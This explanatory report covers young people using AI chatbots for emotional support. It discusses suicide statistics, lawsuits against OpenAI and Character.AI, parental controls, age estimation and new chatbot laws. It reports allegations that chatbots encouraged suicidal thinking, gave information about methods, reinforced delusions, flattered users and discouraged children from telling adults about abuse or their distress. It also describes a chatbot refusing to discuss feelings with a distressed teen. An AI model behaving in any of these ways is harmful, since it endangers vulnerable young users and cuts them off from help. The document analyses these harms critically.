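In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", according to Cyber Daily. Platformer calculates that this is about 1.2 million people a week, based on more than 800 million weekly users. The figure covers users of all ages, so it doesn't show how many were young.

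The 0.15% figure also doesn't show whether ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. Campbell and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 20% of American high school students had seriously considered suicide in the past year. If each of them had such thoughts in just one week of that year, about 0.4% of students would have them in any given week. ChatGPT's users are a different and mostly older population, and many people with suicidal thoughts tell no one. Still, the calculation shows that a rate of 0.15% could arise even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's thoughts. The same rate could also arise if ChatGPT prevented some suicides and contributed to others.

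Such rare cases are also hard to detect. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would add 400,000 people to the weekly total. Users who only hinted would be missing from that total. The estimate still establishes the scale of the problem. If a chatbot mishandled 1% of 1.2 million such users, that would be 12,000 people a week.

It is not known how often ChatGPT's replies about suicide fall short in real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that an October 2025 update raised the share of suicide-related replies that met OpenAI's standard from 77% to 91%. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its new mental health tests around cases its models were getting wrong, so it would be a mistake to apply the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people. The models have also changed since then.

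Nagata and colleagues cite a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That share is alarmingly high, but we can't tell from a survey answer what the chatbot wrote or what the adolescent had asked for.

*Children Are Turning To AI Chatbots For Mental Health Support* (Martin, 2026) reports that Childline, in Britain, held 367 counselling sessions in which AI came up between April and September 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier. The rise may be partly because more children now use chatbots. Some children described chatbots that had discouraged them from telling a safe adult about abuse or told them it wasn't abuse.

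### Deaths and lawsuits

Families have sued over several deaths. The first widely known case concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died in 2024 after months of talking to a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that the product had drawn him into a harmful relationship and failed to get him help when he mentioned suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused his death.

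In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best-known case against the company, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the claims as wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In its court reply that November, OpenAI denied causing his death, argued that he had broken its terms of use and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

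The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026. The plaintiffs, some of them adults, allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and told people how to harm themselves. The cases concern GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One judge will handle the preparations for trial, but coordination is not a ruling on the allegations. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, so the proceeding was still at an early stage.

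A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

The full chat records could show what ChatGPT wrote in each case. It is much harder to establish whether the person would have lived without ChatGPT, since most people who die by suicide have several problems at once. The cases are also a poor guide to how common such deaths are. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* cites a review of 36 cases reported in the media in which the worst outcomes were more common among adolescents, but journalists may be more likely to report the death of a child.

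### When a chatbot points to help

Some people credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study of adult students who used an AI companion, and 3% of them said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, and a survey can't include anyone who died.

Chatbots can also respond well in simulated crises. In one conversation from the Singapore tests, a general-purpose chatbot acknowledged the danger, asked whether the person intended to act, gave local crisis contacts and built on the person's concern for their family.

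It is less clear how often referrals lead people to get help. The review describes interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. Chatbots had referred them to a crisis line, but none reported calling one, and some found the referral distressing. Researchers who checked the emergency contacts given by 29 chatbots also found that some were wrong. If OpenAI's count in the Raine case is right, ChatGPT told a boy more than 100 times to seek help, but he still didn't get the help he needed.

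Counsellors have had some success by asking what stops a person from calling a helpline and then helping with that obstacle. If a teenager is afraid that the helpline will tell her parents, for instance, a chatbot could explain what the service keeps private. Nobody has yet tested whether more young people call when a chatbot does this.

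## Which safeguards exist, and do they work?

Companies and lawmakers have introduced many safeguards for young people who confide in chatbots, but there is hardly any evidence yet on whether these prevent harm. Laws in California and Illinois are already in force, and stricter ones in California and New York start in 2027. Congress was still arguing over its own bills in mid-November 2026.

### What companies do

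Many chatbots check age only by asking for a date of birth, which a 12-year-old can make up. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as how long they have had an account and what time of day they are active. Adults whom the software mistakes for minors can prove their age, for instance with a selfie.

Software that estimates users' ages will miss some minors and mistake some adults for minors. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 users are under 18, and the software classifies 90% of each group correctly. It misses 100 minors and labels 900 adults as minors, so half of the people it labels as minors are adults. The company can miss fewer minors by treating users as minors when the software is unsure, but then more adults have to provide a photo or an identity document to get the full product.

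Knowing a user's age helps only if the chatbot behaves differently as a result. In the SAFE-Teen tests, chatbots failed much less often when the researchers told them that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. This is probably the best evidence that any company safeguard works, although the teenagers were simulated and the chatbots still missed many hints of suicide risk.

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, block its use at certain hours and turn off features such as memory, but they can't read the conversations. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it, but the parent is notified if that happens. These controls help only families that set them up, and a teenager who confides in a chatbot because they trust nobody at home probably won't have linked their account to a parent's.

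OpenAI also alerts linked parents if its software and then a human reviewer find signs that the teenager may be in acute distress. Because few teenagers are in immediate danger in any one week, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 teenage users are in immediate danger. Software that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises 1,089 alarms, 999 of them false. If reviewers dismiss nine in ten of the false alarms and keep all the real ones, parents get 90 correct alerts and about 100 mistaken ones.

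Many parents would accept that ratio if the alternative was missing a suicide attempt. But a girl whose parents get an alert about song lyrics she wrote may stop being honest with the chatbot, or switch to one without alerts. She also loses some privacy, because a stranger has read her conversation.

ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions, and most general-purpose chatbots refer users to crisis lines. No published trial appears to have tested whether break prompts shorten chats or leave users feeling better. The little evidence on referrals suggests that people often don't call the crisis line.

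Some companies also limit friend-like behaviour, for instance by training a chatbot not to claim feelings. Such limits could make attachment less likely, but nobody has followed adolescents for long enough to find out. The limits probably won't stop chatbots from agreeing too readily, because a chatbot that sounds like a machine can still take the user's side.

### What the law requires

The table shows the main laws in the United States and Britain.

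| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Crisis referral for all users; AI notices and break reminders for known minors | Customer service bots, some game bots and voice assistants |
| California, Adam's Law | Signed; starts in 2027 | Age checks, time limits, parental controls, limits on friend-like behaviour | The same, plus chatbots that colleges or employers provide only for study or work |
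| New York, 2026 law | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 | Age checks; ban on 12 kinds of feature for minors | Adults |
| Illinois, AI therapy law | In force since August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | Self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy |
| UK, Online Safety Act | In force | Protection from illegal content and content harmful to children | Many one-to-one chatbots, under the Act as passed in 2023 |

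California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines as any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in their legal analysis, *Adam's Law*, that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. A broad definition suits emotional support because, as Neugnot-Cerioli points out, a general chatbot can become a companion in private.

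Under SB 243, operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps against sexual content. A child who has given a false age therefore misses these extra protections. The break reminder also comes too late for most people, since even the heaviest user in the experiment by Fang and colleagues averaged less than half an hour a day.

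From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. These figures will not measure how many users got help.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, named after Adam Raine. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators either to determine each user's age or to apply the protections for children to everyone. In an app, they will mostly rely on an age bracket from the phone's operating system. In a browser, they will need another method. Eichen and Leong report that the state's proposed rules allow facial analysis or an identity document, but not a user's own statement of age.

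From July 2027, operators that admit children must do the following, among other things:

- Limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.
- Respond to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by notifying a linked parent or giving the child a direct route to a crisis line.
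- Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming emotions, simulating romance, flattering excessively or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support.
- Take reasonable measures to stop it from trying to diagnose or treat the child, unless it is a regulated medical device.

Under California's new law, if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator will have to either alert a parent or offer the crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents, which is stricter than the law's text. Operators that notify a parent must tell the child, and they don't have to notify a parent who might seriously harm the child. Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable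 and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

The time limits would do little for some of the young people in this research. The one-hour limit would not have stopped the 16-year-old boy who feared a brain tumour, because he asked all five questions within 55 minutes. Turning off memory could prevent a chatbot from building a relationship with him, but it could also prevent the chatbot from detecting that he had asked the same question the day before. The law lets operators use information "necessary to ensure the child's safety", but it is unclear whether a repeated worry about tumours would qualify.

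It is also unclear how much the rule on diagnosis forbids. A chatbot could presumably still tell the girl with the knee scan what "lesion" means. But if it told her that the spot was probably harmless, a cautious company might consider that a diagnosis, even if the radiologist had written the same thing in the report.

Adam's Law also has two odd gaps. It removes SB 243's duties towards known minors, apparently from January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until July. As written, the law seems to let operators stop sending children break reminders for those six months. It also doesn't require companies with revenue below $500 million a year to have an independent safety audit until 2032. That probably exempts most makers of AI companions until then, though AI companions did worse in crisis tests than most general-purpose chatbots.

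New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law in October that bans 12 categories of chatbot feature for minors. The banned features include pretending to be human and building emotional dependency, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), and each violation can cost $25,000. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer an age check that doesn't require government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst, told LaCasse that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For instance, "I'm glad you told me" could be politeness or a step towards dependency.

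Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054* forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act covers patients of all ages and sets penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with consent, notes on recorded sessions. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, which the Act defines as including "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress.

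But that definition covers only clinical or professional settings, and the Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. So a therapist in Chicago can't give a 17-year-old client a supervised chatbot that comforts him between sessions, but the client can probably get the same comfort from ChatGPT without supervision. The law may protect people from products presented as therapists, but it does little for the much larger number who use general-purpose chatbots, and it could keep professionals from offering something safer.

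**US federal action.** Congress has so far left chatbot regulation to the states, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots this year. The House passed a package of child safety bills in late June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four other proposals, some on chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". In mid-November, senators still hoped to pass online safety rules with the annual defence bill, according to Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026).

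One proposed safeguard, the SAFE KIDS Act, deals directly with emotional support. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the bill in June, partly out of concern that children rely on chatbots for comfort (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, but it set no new rules.

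**The UK.** Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output or their own characters with other users, or if it searches several websites. The Act therefore covers a platform where people publish characters for others to talk to, but it may not cover a private conversation with a chatbot that doesn't search the web. Ministers have said they want to close this gap. Even a chatbot the Act covers could probably give a child false reassurance about a stomach pain without breaching the Act, because the duties mainly concern illegal content and material such as encouragement of suicide.

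### Advice for clinicians, schools and parents

In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned that chatbots and wellness apps lack the evidence and regulation needed to ensure users' safety. It advised people not to use them in place of a qualified professional and urged clinicians to ask patients about their use. Clinicians probably need to ask because most young people who seek this kind of advice from chatbots tell nobody.

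Parents often hear that they should ask about chatbot use with curiosity and not punish the answer. Suppose a mother finds that her 14-year-old son has been telling a chatbot about being bullied. If she takes his phone away, he loses the chatbot and learns to hide the next one. She could instead ask what he likes about talking to it, what it told him to do and whether he did it. If he asks it the same question every night, she could also ask how he knows when to stop, which may reveal whether he wants information or reassurance.

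Parents can listen first and still set limits, such as putting the phone in the kitchen at eleven. The advice to ask in this way rests on clinical experience and common sense, but no trial seems to have tested whether it changes what young people do.

The most concrete suggestions for schools and universities come from *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends that universities define chatbots as tools for information and for finding support, not as counselling. A university that offers one should decide in advance who oversees it and what happens in an emergency. Students should learn, before they type anything personal, what the chatbot stores, for how long and who can read it.

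### Two messages before a chat

Zhang and colleagues based these suggestions on an experiment in March and April 2026 with 768 college students, whose average age was about 21. Each student read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of an imaginary chatbot introduced by their university for questions about stress, sleep and similar problems. One description included a privacy assurance, which promised to collect little personal information and protect it. Another included a warning that the chatbot could not replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis help, and that students in severe distress should contact a professional. The third included both messages, and the fourth included neither.

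The students then rated how much they agreed with a series of statements on a scale of 1 to 5. "Calibrated trust" in the table means seeing the chatbot as useful while recognising its limits.

| Messages | Calibrated trust | Risk of relying on it too much | Willingness to use it appropriately | Intention to seek professional help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.34 | 3.10 | 3.28 | 3.34 |
| Privacy only | 3.55 | 3.03 | 3.66 | 3.39 |
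| Warning only | 3.49 | 2.66 | 3.48 | 3.77 |
| Both | 3.98 | 2.42 | 4.00 | 3.96 |

The warning accounted for most of the increase in students' intention to seek help. Alone, it raised intention by 0.43 points (an effect size of about 0.6), compared with 0.62 points (about 0.9) for both messages together. The warning also slightly increased students' willingness to use the chatbot. The two messages together raised trust by more than the sum of their separate effects.

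These effects are large for a few sentences of text, but they may partly reflect students repeating what they had just read. The warning told students to contact a professional if their distress was severe, and the questionnaire then asked whether they would do so. Students who had simply read the warning carefully would score higher. The researchers also excluded people who failed an attention check or answered too fast, while real users often skim. Students in the survey read the warning once, and it may have much less effect by the fiftieth time they see it.

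The experiment also measured intentions to seek help rather than actual visits. Participants were not necessarily distressed, and none talked to a chatbot or had a chance to book an appointment. A student may intend to see a counsellor but then find a six-week waiting list or feel too ashamed to go. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the messages in working chatbots and recording whether people click through to services or use a referral.

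The privacy result needs even more caution. The assurance increased students' trust in the chatbot and their willingness to use it, although they had only the researchers' word that it was true. A company that made the same promise and broke it would presumably get the same increase in trust. Such assurances are therefore useful only if someone checks that they are true.

### Should minors be kept out?

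Some campaigners and lawmakers think safeguards are not enough. Common Sense Media advised in 2025 that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that October, would ban companions for minors nationwide. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) describes a state bill that would have kept children from using companions that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations. Governor Newsom vetoed it because he feared that it could lead to a total ban for minors. Character.AI decided on its own ban, according to Bay City News' *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

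Supporters of a ban can point to the tests in which companion chatbots did far worse with suicidal users than most general-purpose chatbots. They can also argue that children would be giving up an unproven benefit, since there is almost no trial evidence that companions help under-18s. A ban is also simpler than a list of forbidden behaviours, which a company has to enforce across millions of unpredictable conversations.

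Opponents fear that a ban would remove the only help that some young people will accept. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues for parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms, and considers blanket bans and age verification ineffective ideas borrowed from social media regulation. Civil liberties groups add that a service can't exclude children without checking adults' ages too. An article in Techdirt argues that the House package would push services to verify everyone's age, which would harm privacy and free expression.

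Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, criticises a federal bill for putting parents in charge whatever the family's circumstances. A parent's involvement probably protects most teenagers, but for a gay teenager with hostile parents, or a girl whose father hits her, it could close off a safe way to ask for help.

How much harm a ban would do depends on what young people would do instead. Only a few of the AI users in the OxWell survey had no other help, but they could lose the most. Others might switch, as many adults did when the support app Ash left Britain, and could end up using a chatbot with weaker safeguards. A ban that covered only reputable companies could therefore make things worse.

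The evidence supports banning minors from companion chatbots more strongly than banning them from general-purpose ones. Companions have shown more dangerous behaviour, and a teenager who lost access to one could still ask a general-purpose chatbot how to tell a friend about feeling lonely. Banning minors from general-purpose chatbots would also take away help with homework and plain explanations of medical terms.

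A company could also let minors use its chatbot but have it refuse to discuss feelings. Its lawyers may consider this the safest choice, because under Adam's Law families can sue over harm from several kinds of bad reply, and a polite refusal followed by a helpline number carries less legal risk. But a 15-year-old who writes that everyone would be better off without her may take "I can't talk about that" as another rejection and close the app before anyone has asked whether she is in danger.

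Pulipaka and colleagues found that instructing chatbots to be both accurate and warm made them agree less without making their replies colder.
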